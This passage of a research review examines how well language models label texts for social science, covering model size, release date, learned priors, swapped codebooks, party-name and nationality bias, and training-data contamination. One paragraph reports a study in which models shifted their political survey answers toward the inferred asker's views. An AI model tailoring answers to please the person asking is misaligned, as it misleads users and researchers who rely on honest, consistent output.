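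A direct test would run the same models on both kinds of material, with at least two calibrated people coding every text. Researchers could then shorten the ritual descriptions to the relevant passage and, separately, replace the one-line definitions with a proper codebook. If shorter passages closed the gap on singing, length was the problem. If the codebook closed it, the models had lacked instructions that the human coders had worked out for themselves. If neither did, the problem would be in the models, and researchers could next examine their size and training.

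## Model size

A model with 70 billion parameters can store far more from its training than a model with 1 billion, and it does more computation on each token. This could help it follow a codebook's instructions, which require it to apply definitions while reading the text and then reply with one of the allowed labels. Small models often struggle with this. Two models with about seven billion parameters did worse when Nakamura and colleagues gave them a longer, clearer codebook. *Magic Words or Methodical Work* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which larger models learned label schemes that contradicted the usual meanings of words, while smaller models relied more on the associations they already had.

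Larger models may also contain more factual knowledge. A tweet mocking an obscure junior minister, for example, makes sense only to a reader who has heard of her. Larger models may be better, too, at inferring what a passage means when no single sentence states it. Llama 3.2 3B took nearly all of Haman's sarcastic posts literally, although the clues were in the text.

Models from different developers also differ in training and release date, so comparisons within a model family test these ideas best. These comparisons still don't isolate size perfectly, because developers often make the smaller versions by distillation, training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. McLaren and colleagues note that both Gemma 3 and Qwen3 use distillation. A within-family comparison therefore helps users choose which version of a model to download, but it may understate how badly a small model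 would do without a large one to learn from.

### Eighteen models on 37 tasks

A replication project from September 2025 compared 16 open-weight models of different sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, within the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The project used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies. The texts included British party manifestos, tweets, news articles and essays in which eleven-year-olds imagined their lives at 25. Each task had five to seven prompts, and the models produced 13 million labels in total, all at temperature 0.

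The researchers calculated F1 scores, but they mainly wanted to know how the labels would affect a study's findings. For example, a political scientist might use sentences labelled as economically left-wing or right-wing to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses like this, each once with human labels and once with a model's. Their main measure, which they call LLM hacking risk, is how often model labels lead to a different statistical conclusion from human labels. It gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a significant difference and hypotheses where they don't.

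| Parameters | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B to 1.7B | 50.3% | 45.9% | 42.9% | 50.2% |
| 3B to 4B | 42.2% | 40.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% |
| 7B to 8B | 36.6% | 35.0% | 36.9% | – |
| 27B to 32B | – | 31.5% | 34.6% | 33.2% |
| 70B to 72B | 31.6% | 31.8% | – | – |

In every family, the risk falls quickly at first as models get larger, then levels off. Average F1 rises sharply among the small models and much less above about 30 billion parameters. GPT-4o had the lowest risk, at 31.2%, just below that of Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download.

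The researchers generally removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the table shows how model size affects agreement on fairly clear texts. The effect might be larger or smaller on the texts that split Nakamura and colleagues' coders.

### What each doubling buys

Because the models differ in size by a factor of up to 72, it helps to count in doublings. The gain per doubling is

(risk of the smaller model − risk of the larger model) / log₂(larger size / smaller size)

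Llama's risk falls from 50.3% to 36.6% between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is three doublings, or about 4.6 percentage points per doubling. Between 8 and 70 billion, a little over three more doublings, it falls by only 5 points, or about 1.6 per doubling.

| Family | Smaller models | Points per doubling | Larger models | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B to 8B | 4.6 | 8B to 70B | 1.6 |
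| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B to 7B | 4.9 | 7B to 72B | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B to 8B | 2.7 | 8B to 32B | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 4B | 5.9 | 4B to 27B | 1.9 |

If Llama kept gaining 1.6 points with each doubling in size, four more doublings would bring it to about 1.1 trillion parameters, and the risk would still be about 25%. In the same project, analysing 1,000 human-labelled texts without the models gave a risk of about 20%.

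Assigning labels at random gave a risk of about 53%, so the two 1B models did barely better than random labelling on this measure, though their errors were different from those of random labels. Random labels almost never reveal a real difference between groups, but they also rarely produce a false one. Llama 1B's labels revealed more of the real differences and produced many more false ones.

These figures may also overstate how well the small models performed. Averaged over the tasks, about 6% of Llama 1B's replies didn't match any of the allowed labels, compared with about 1% for Llama 70B. The researchers excluded every combination of model, task and prompt in which more than 1% of replies were unusable. The small models were therefore judged only on prompts where at least 99% of their replies were usable, which probably makes the gap between sizes look narrower than it is.

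### Errors that size reduces, and one that it doesn't

The overall risk combines three kinds of wrong conclusion. Model labels can show a significant difference where human labels show none, miss a difference that human labels show, or show it in the opposite direction. Comparing the smallest and largest models in each family shows that size affects these three errors differently.

| Family | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
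|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 70B | 26% → 26% | 59% → 32% | 16% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 72B | 33% → 27% | 46% → 32% | 13% → 4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B → 32B | 27% → 30% | 50% → 33% | 9% → 6% |
| Gemma 3, 1B → 27B | 31% → 27% | 53% → 35% | 16% → 5% |

Larger models miss far fewer real differences and seldom reverse their direction. But they produce false differences almost as often as the smallest models do, and slightly more often in the Qwen3 family. A plausible explanation is that small models make many scattered errors, which obscure real differences, while errors in a consistent direction persist at every size. For example, if a model tends to label a certain kind of language as right-wing, and one party uses that language more, labeling other text more accurately won't remove the false difference.

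The researchers also tested directly whether each regression coefficient from the model's labels differed from the one based on human labels. This avoids counting a result as wrong just because it fell just on the other side of the significance cutoff. In this stricter comparison, the coefficients differed for 42% of hypotheses with Llama 1B and 35% with Llama 70B, a drop of only seven percentage points for a seventyfold increase in size.

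### Where the curve goes flat

In the Qwen2.5 family, the overall risk was nearly the same for the 32-billion-parameter model (31.5%) and the 72-billion-parameter model (31.8%). Of the 36 tasks with published figures for both models, the larger model had a lower risk on 19 and a higher risk on 15, and the two models tied on the other two.

The result was strongly affected by one task, guessing an American politician's party from a tweet, on which the 72B model's risk was 50%, against 28% for the 32B model. Without that task, the larger model would have done slightly better on average. It also did slightly better on the coefficient test, with differences on 34.6% of hypotheses, against 36.0% for the smaller model. The extra 40 billion parameters may therefore have helped, but too little to show up reliably across 37 varied tasks.

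The smallest models in the newer Qwen3 family had lower risks than the Qwen2.5 models nearest in size. But Qwen3-32B had a risk of 34.6%, about three percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-32B. About a third of that gap comes from the same party-guessing task, on which Qwen3-32B had a risk of 66%.

The test conditions might account for some of the rest. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, which is one of their main advantages, but the researchers capped every reply at 20 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. The cap doesn't seem to have cut off Qwen3-32B's labels, since only about 2% of its replies were unusable, against about 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. McLaren and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B as a reasoning model and found it was one of the two best of six models, well ahead of Qwen2.5-72B. Their tasks and prompts were different, so the cap may not be the whole explanation,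 but the replication project's figures are only weak evidence that Qwen3-32B is a worse annotator.

### Size helps on some tasks and not others

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the risks for three Llama models:

| Task | 1B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| Relevance of news articles | 57% | 11% | 7% |
| Economic left or right in manifestos | 56% | 17% | 7% |
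| Issues in open-ended survey answers | 50% | 29% | 23% |
| Fake news | 52% | 42% | 42% |
| Misinformation | 35% | 39% | 35% |
| Detailed frames in tweets | 50% | 59% | 53% |
| Location in children's essays | 53% | 47% | 53% |

Several of these tasks had only 20 to 40 hypotheses, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss for that reason. On humour and economic ideology, labels from Llama 70B led to nearly the same conclusions as human labels, while those from Llama 1B led to wrong conclusions about half the time or slightly less. On misinformation and detailed frames, Llama 70B did no better than Llama 1B.

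The results for fake news and misinformation fit poorly with the idea that large models label better because they have learned more facts. Whether a claim is false often depends on facts outside the text, so models that have learned more facts should do better on these tasks. Perhaps the relevant facts were too obscure or too recent for any of these models to have learned. Or the models may have learned enough facts but separated true from false differently from the people who made the reference labels.

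Models probably fail at the framing task for a different reason. The detailed version had ten categories, and a tweet about content moderation can easily fit more than one. If the instructions don't specify which label takes priority, a larger model can't determine it any better than a smaller one. On the Cold War documents, a codebook that covered mixed cases helped most of the recent models.

### How much the choice of model explains

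The researchers also ran a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion. Each of its 1.4 million observations records whether one model, with one prompt, reached the same conclusion as the human labels on one hypothesis. They then divided the variance that the regression explained among the predictors:

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
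| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance cutoff | 10.2% |
| F1 score | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| F1's varying effect across tasks | 1.9% |
| Everything else, including prompt type | under 1% |

The choice of model has little apparent effect in the regression, which includes the F1 score as a separate predictor. A better model avoids wrong conclusions largely by labelling more texts correctly, so the regression attributes much of its advantage to F1. The remaining effect of model choice is closer to the difference between two models with the same F1 score on a task.

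The regression explained only 15% of the variance in whether conclusions were right, and these are shares of that 15%. The task therefore accounts for about 3% of all the variance, F1 for about 1%, and the model for less than half a percent. Low totals are normal when every outcome is either right or wrong, because even a good predictor can't identify which individual cases will fail. The shares are useful for comparing predictors, but they don't show how much a researcher would gain by switching models.

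The plain averages show that the model matters much more than the 2.5% figure suggests. Average risk falls by 19 points from the worst model to the best, which is a large improvement. The task still matters more, as it did in the political science studies. For Llama 70B alone, risk ranges from 4% on humour to 62% on a task about factuality.

General ability is related to risk in much the same way as size. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, were available for eight of the Llama and Qwen models. Those that answered more than half of the questions correctly had an average risk of about 30%, while those that scored below 20% had risks close to 50%. Within a family, though, larger models also score higher, and eight models from two developers are too few to show whether ability predicts good annotation better than parameter count does.

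### Families that don't improve smoothly

McLaren and colleagues varied size within three families and got more erratic results. They used four political science tasks:

- rating how far speakers in the Council of the European Union approved of a proposal, on a scale from 1 to 5
- deciding whether sentences from European Parliament speeches made the effects of climate change seem near or distant
- labelling news about the American economy as positive or negative
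- sorting New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight policy topics

Every model received the same instructions, without examples, and ran on the same hardware. McLaren and colleagues compressed all the models in the same way, to about four bits per parameter, so that the large ones would fit.

Gemma 3, tested from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, improved fairly steadily with size and then levelled off, much as it had in the replication project. Qwen3 went up and down from one size to the next but trended upwards overall. DeepSeek R1 did best at 8 billion parameters, fell sharply at the next sizes and recovered only partly at 70 billion.

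DeepSeek's smaller versions come from two model families, which partly explains its result. DeepSeek trained existing models from other developers on reasoning samples from the full 671B version of R1, using Qwen2.5 models for the 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B versions and Llama models for the 8B and 70B versions. The peak at 8B therefore partly reflects the difference between Llama and Qwen. McLaren and colleagues discovered this only when they investigated the strange scores, because the download names don't identify the original models.

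Different base models can't fully explain the decline, however, because the 8B version also scored higher than the 70B version, and both started from Llama. The decline came from economic news and policy topics, while larger versions generally did better on the other two tasks. The 70B version also had trouble following the requested reply format, which may have lowered its score.

Some of the rises and falls in Qwen3's scores are probably due to chance. McLaren and colleagues used the models' default settings, which leave some randomness in the labels, and parts of the test were very small. Only about 11% of the 1,037 climate sentences mentioned environmental impacts. Roughly 45 were specific enough for the question about near and distant effects, and about 15 of those were "distant". When F1 weights the two categories equally, a few changed labels can move the score noticeably. In the replication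 project, which averaged over 37 tasks, Qwen3's risk fell with each increase in model size.

Across many tasks, a larger model usually does at least as well as a smaller one in the same family, but neither study supports a rule that it will do better on a particular task. The advantage is reliable mainly when the smaller model has only a few billion parameters. Above that size, the smaller model can easily score higher in a test on one project's texts.

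### Models of unknown size

Most commercial models can't appear on a graph like this because their developers don't disclose parameter counts. GPT-4o had a slightly lower risk than GPT-4o-mini (31.2% against 33.1%), and the names suggest which is larger, but not by how much. The size difference is also unknown for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, which Nakamura and colleagues included among their 13 models. The smaller version may also be trained differently, so these pairs don't isolate size as well as open-weight families do.

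Price is an imperfect substitute for model size because it also depends on the kind of model. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested a commercial "decision model", which chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text and costs a small fraction as much as leading language models. On 18 social science tasks, its stated confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than that of 16 out of 19 language models, while three leading models did better. On one task, spotting empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, it was highly confident but did little better than chance.

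Even a published size can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model has both a total size and a smaller active size. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups per token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has about 20 billion parameters in total but uses 3.6 billion per token. In McLaren and colleagues' comparison, it tied for first place with Qwen3-32B, ahead of three dense models with 70 billion parameters or more. Those models were about three and a half times its total size and about twenty times its active size. Total size is probably the better guide to how much a model can store, and active size to how much computation it does per token, but neither predicts the ranking here.

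### Newer models are often smaller

Release date fits that ranking much better:

| Model | Parameters | Released | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | July 2024 | Lowest two |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | September 2024 | Lowest two |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70B | January 2025 | Middle |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | February 2025 | Middle |
| Qwen3 | 32B | May 2025 | Highest two |
| GPT-OSS | 20B (3.6B active) | August 2025 | Highest two |

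The two oldest models came last and the two newest came first, even though the newest were less than half the size of the oldest. This is probably because developers found better ways to train models in the intervening year, not because size makes annotation worse. The two newest are also reasoning models, so their lead could come from newer training, reasoning, or both. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model too but finished in the middle, which suggests that reasoning alone wasn't enough.

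Studies that mix old and new models can make size look more important than it is. If the small models are also the older ones, as they often are when researchers reuse a familiar 7B model as a low-compute baseline, some of the apparent effect of size is due to age. Of the 13 models Nakamura and colleagues tested, the clear failure was Mistral 7B, which was both the oldest and one of the two smallest.

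Yet neither age nor size explains that failure well. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B came out only two and four months after that version of Mistral, and all three have seven or eight billion parameters. On the more reliable political science tasks, Llama and Qwen scored in the same range as the newer models, while Mistral scored below it. The difference must therefore come mostly from how their developers built and trained them.

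## Training data and learned ideas of what a label means

Training data might explain why Llama and Qwen models labelled political texts better than a Mistral model of the same size, but so might several other differences. Developers filter their text in different ways, train on it for different lengths of time, and tune the result with different instructions and human ratings. Most don't publish their training data, so outsiders who want to measure its effect can't even describe how it differs between models.

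Two kinds of study could isolate the effect of training data. In an experiment, researchers would train copies of one model on different text, keep everything else the same, and have each copy label the same test set. Alternatively, they could use fully open models, whose developers publish the training text as well as the parameters, and search that text for anything that might influence a label. A search takes fewer resources, but it can only show that the data and labels are correlated.

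Training data could affect agreement in at least four ways. It gives a model an idea of what a label such as "toxic" means before the model receives any codebook, and researchers call this idea a prior. The data may also give the model a political or cultural slant, contain little text in some languages or on some subjects, or include the texts that researchers later use to test the model. Most of the evidence concerns priors and political slant.

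### Priors about toxicity

Toxicity is useful for studying priors because researchers define it in many ways. Some count only attacks on people for their race, religion or gender, while others count any disruptive behaviour in an online game. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic. They then used text-comparison software to measure how close each explanation was to the official definition in each of six datasets, giving 54 model-dataset pairs.

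Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately. The correlation was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62, so closeness accounted for about a sixth of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between datasets. That interval would be right for 54 independent pairs, but these pairs come from only nine models, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Generally better models might also be better at both explaining and labeling toxicity, without one causing the other.

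If a prior were only a default, supplying the dataset's own definition should replace it. Doing so raised the models' average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of their labels. On a yes-or-no label every change either corrects an error or creates one, so

corrected − spoiled = 1.7

corrected + spoiled = 11.3

The definition therefore corrected about 6.5% of all labels and changed about 4.8% from right to wrong, so nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

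Casanova and colleagues also tried labelled examples and automatically optimised prompts. Across all these attempts, the models corrected only 34.8% of their original errors. They corrected about half of the errors made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only a fifth of those made with more than 90%. A strong prior would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in the reference labels, since a confident "error" may be a correct answer.

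The most direct test gave the models a definition borrowed from a different dataset:

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | – | 87.0% |
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | 23.1% | 88.1% |
| Toxicity, from the GameTox dataset | 79.6% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
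| Offensive language, from Twitter | 81.9% | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | 9.2% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | 76.4% | 13.3% | 88.5% |

The models clearly used the definitions. With the two narrow hate-speech definitions, they flagged too few texts, by 7 and 12 percentage points. With the very broad definition of gaming toxicity, they flagged too many, by 13 points. Yet at least three quarters of the labels stayed the same under every definition. Casanova and colleagues attribute this stability to the prior, but a careful person's labels would often stay the same too, because many comments are harmless, or abusive, by any definition.

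Confidence hardly moved, so it gives a researcher no warning that the definition is wrong for the data.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that the wording of the definition matters more than the choice of model, citing a spread of 17 points between definitions and 5 between models. But the 17-point spread comes from a single dataset, while the 5-point spread is an average. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy varied by about 6 points between the borrowed definitions and about 5.5 points between models, so the two mattered about equally.

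A prior can also affect which people a model agrees with. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, studied labels for emotions and moral values. To measure each model's prior, they gave it examples that paired texts with labels at random, which show the available labels but not how to use them. They then gave it 45 properly labelled examples from one person. The closer that person's labels were to the model's prior, the better the model matched them afterwards, and this relationship was statistically significant in all but one comparison. Models generally matched most individual annotators better than they matched the majority label. A model can therefore score low against a majority vote and still agree well with some of the people who voted, although this study followed only about half a dozen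 annotators per dataset.

### Codebooks with the labels swapped

A label's name and its definition normally lead to the same answer, so an ordinary accuracy test can't show which of them a model used. The difference matters when a codebook defines a label in a way that differs from everyday usage. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of two projects that count protests, one of which includes rallies in support of a person or cause while the other explicitly excludes them. A model that relies on the meaning of "protest" it learned in training can't match both projects' labels.

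Halterman and Keith tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1-8B apply a category's written definition or rely on its name, using a twelve-category codebook for political violence in Pakistan. In one test they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". In another they kept the names but attached each to a different definition. In a third they added a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and then added a sentence about elephants to the text. A coder who applied the written rules would pass all three tests. Both models did worse with neutral or swapped names and did poorly on the elephant rule.

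The models made similar errors on unaltered codebooks. Mistral gave a welfare label to a manifesto sentence about education funding, although the codebook's definition of that label excludes education. It also picked "rally" for a news report that fitted the definition of a demonstration, apparently because the word appeared in the first sentence.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, found more evidence that models do use definitions. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify what one political actor did to another, using a codebook with unintuitive distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as a form of yielding. Average F1 was 0.46 when the models were given only the names of the 15 categories and 0.63 when they were given detailed definitions, examples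 and rules for difficult cases.

On a smaller set of texts, He and colleagues replaced the category names with neutral ones. F1 was 0.52 with the detailed codebook but only 0.15 with labelled examples and no full definitions, so the models could work from definitions when the names were uninformative. When they attached the names to the wrong definitions, F1 fell to 0.08, close to what random guessing among 15 categories would give. However, the altered prompts still used some of the original names in the instructions and examples, which gave the models contradictory guidance. He and colleagues caution that the low score can't be attributed to familiar names alone.

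In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited models by moving each definition, with its clarifications and examples, to a different category name and recording what the models did when they didn't follow the swapped definition. If the definition of a riot is under "assassination", a model that follows the codebook should label a riot "assassination", and one that relies on the usual meaning of the names should label it "riot".

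| Texts and model | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, Mistral 7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan, Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos, Mistral 7B | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| US protests, Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

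Mistral followed the new definitions about as often as chance on protests and only slightly more often than chance on violence and manifestos. The larger Llama model followed them more often on protests and violence but never on manifestos, which have 49 categories. Llama's figures come from 200 texts and one rearrangement per dataset, while Mistral's come from 1,000 texts and ten rearrangements, so small differences between the models mean little.

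The last column suggests that models don't simply fall back on their training. If Mistral had ignored the definitions, it should have labelled violence in Pakistan about as accurately as usual. Its F1 on these texts was about 0.55 with the unaltered codebook, but with the swapped one it kept the original label only 21% of the time. The new definitions evidently disrupted its labelling, but Mistral didn't consistently follow them.

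Mishra and colleagues then trained Mistral and Llama 3.1-8B further on thousands of human-labelled texts from each dataset and repeated the audit. Under the normal codebook, both models matched the past coders' labels more often on all three datasets. But they also kept the original label more often when the codebook changed, by 5 to 29 percentage points, and became reliably better at following the new definitions in only one of the six cases, by 2 points. Because the same model labels the same texts before and after the extra training, the comparison comes close to showing a prior being formed.

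Labelled examples in the prompt had much more influence than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar labelled texts to the codebook for violence in Pakistan, Mistral's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. They also gave every definition a new name. Mistral's F1 under the new names was below 0.03 when the examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset, when the examples used the new ones. Good examples can therefore override a model's learned idea of what a label means when a definition can't. Much of this may be simple copying, however, because taking the most common label among the 20 similar texts, without a language model, recovered 93% of the improvement on the Pakistani data.

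These swaps are more extreme than anything in a normal project. A human coder who found riots defined under "assassination" might assume a printing error and keep using the ordinary meanings. Neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues gave people the altered codebooks. Real codebooks usually keep a label's ordinary meaning but adjust what it covers, for example by excluding education from "welfare". The education and elephant cases suggest that small models miss such rules too, but they don't show how often a current frontier model would.

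What a model has already learned about a label may interfere most on familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) compared expert definitions with altered and swapped ones. On general tasks, models tended to default to what they had already learned about a label, while definitions helped more in specialised domains. This suggests that a definition should be more useful for a concept that is rare in training text, such as climate security, than for toxicity.

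### How a party's name changes a label

Models also learn priors about the people and organisations that a text mentions. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had used the same statements in 2018 to study bias in ten human coders. A typical statement reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", with or without a party's name after "We". Coders decide whether the statement is positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

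Vallejo Vera and Driggers had four models label every statement with no party named and with each of four parties named. Each model did this ten times at temperature 0, and they used the most common label. Average alpha with the human coders was 0.56 for Llama 3.1-70B, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three are below 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions.

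Naming the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely. Naming the centre-left Social Democrats made one 6.7 points more likely, while naming the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. The human coders had reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report in the published version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), that the shifts persisted even when the prompt told the models to ignore party labels. Statements that a model had called neutral were the most likely to change, which suggests that the models rely on the party's name when the text alone doesn't settle the label.

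Naming the party behind a statement can also change how well a model appears to agree with human coders. GPT-4o's alpha with the human coders was 0.68 on statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 on those attributed to the Freedom Party. The Llama models showed no such significant difference.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers argue that the models learned these associations from text that mentions the parties. That is almost certainly true in a broad sense, since a model's knowledge of Austrian parties has to come from its training data. But the experiment changed the prompt, not the training data, so it can't show which texts were responsible or whether a different corpus would have produced a smaller shift.

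A larger experiment varied the author's stated nationality instead of party. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the author. All four models agreed less when the author was "a person from China". On international relations, this description lowered ratings by 24 points for DeepSeek's reasoning model, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini, compared with the same statements with no stated author. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

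The largest drop came from the Chinese model, so a simple preference for the developer's own country can't explain the result. In one case, DeepSeek's model rated agreement with a statement supporting Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as being from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Agreement ratings aren't codebook labels, but a project that leaves authors' names in its texts could have the same problem.

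### Training on partisan text

The clearest experiment on training data uses RoBERTa, a much older kind of language model that needs labelled examples to learn a task. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained copies of RoBERTa on roughly equal amounts of text from left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning ones. They then taught every copy to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings. Any consistent difference between the copies must therefore come from the partisan text.

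| Extra training text | Hate speech, F1 | Misinformation, F1 | Score on hate against Black people | Score on hate against white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 88.4 | – | – |
| Left-leaning news | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 81.8 | 87.3 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 80.7 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 80.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

The partisan text changed overall performance by less than two points on hate speech and by about three on misinformation. It also changed which errors the copies made. Those trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better on hate against white people. The pattern wasn't perfectly regular, since on hate against men the copy trained on right-leaning news did best and the one trained on right-leaning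 Reddit did worst.

So the political content of training data can change labels, though in this experiment it didn't change them much. The effect could be larger in a modern model that works from a codebook alone, because RoBERTa learned each task from tens of thousands of labelled examples, which may have overwritten some of the slant. It could also be smaller, because Feng and colleagues trained each of their copies on one side's text, while a modern model learns from a vast mixture.

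### What open training data show

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the political leanings in the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents and used other language models to sort them by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and each corpus had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The examples used to tune OLMo 3 to follow instructions contained less political material, but left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1.

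Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in each corpus with the model's answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88 across pairs of models and datasets. It was above 0.9 for every version of OLMo 3. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

These figures don't clearly tie each model to its own corpus, because the stances in the corpora were very similar. Their average correlation was 0.96, even though Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training texts didn't overlap. OLMo 3's answers would therefore probably match Falcon2's corpus almost as well as its own. Each correlation between a model and a corpus is also based on only eight points, and any slant in the models that sorted the documents would affect the result. As Ceron and colleagues point out, the correlations don't show that changing the data would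 change the model.

*Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) tested how well seven models identified the stance of political statements in three datasets. Accuracy varied with the political orientation of the task, but the variation was mainly between datasets, and the models performed similarly. The similarity of their training corpora may help explain this. If most models learn a similar slant from similar text, that slant could lower all their scores without explaining why one model agrees with people more than another.

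A model's political slant also depends on more than its training data. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared answers to statements from a German voting-advice tool and found a weaker left-leaning tendency in Llama 3 8B than in larger models, although models in the same family share most of their training text. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), every model's survey answers moved towards the Republican position as the prompt's description of the asker changed from left-wing to right-wing. A score on a political questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how a model will label texts.

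None of these studies connected an open corpus to annotation accuracy. Ceron and colleagues measured opinions, not labels, and Halterman and Keith dropped an early OLMo model from their main tests because it did so badly on the basic ones. OLMo 3 would allow a better attempt. Researchers could count how often its training text uses a term in the codebook's sense, then check whether the model labels more accurately when the text and the codebook agree on a term's meaning.

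### Test texts that models have already seen

Many benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include their texts and perhaps their labels, which researchers call contamination. The model could then repeat a label from memory and score higher than it would on new material.

Casanova and colleagues looked for memorisation by giving models the first 40% of a text and asking them to continue. They compared each continuation with the real ending, using one measure of shared word sequences and two of similar meaning. Within a dataset, better recall did not go with better labelling (correlations were between −0.15 and −0.19), so memorisation probably doesn't explain why some of their nine models labelled toxicity better than others.

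The test would miss some kinds of contamination, though. The models reproduced very little of the texts, with a typical word overlap of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little variation to study. A model can also memorize a label without being able to reproduce the text.

Contamination could even affect the tests with swapped codebooks. A model that had memorised a dataset would keep the original labels even if the definitions were swapped, just as a model with a strong prior would. Halterman and Keith, whose datasets Mishra and colleagues reused, thought it unlikely that the models had seen those datasets in training but couldn't rule it out. Newly written texts, such as Haman's invented posts about research, avoid the problem for models trained before the texts were published.

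A controlled test would train two copies of a model, one with a benchmark in its training data and one without. A simpler test, which requires no new training, would search a model's open training corpus for the benchmark and compare the model's accuracy on texts that appear there with its accuracy on texts that don't. Neither Casanova and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues ran either test, so the size of any advantage in annotation can't be determined from their work.

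### Languages with little training text

The evidence on language coverage is even weaker. Halterman and Keith tested only English texts, as did Mishra and colleagues, and Ceron and colleagues removed documents in other languages from their samples. *Large Means Left* compared two languages and found that models' answers aligned more with left-leaning parties when the statements were in English than when they were in German. This shows that the language of a prompt can change the opinions a model expresses, but German is common online, and the comparison didn't measure annotation accuracy.

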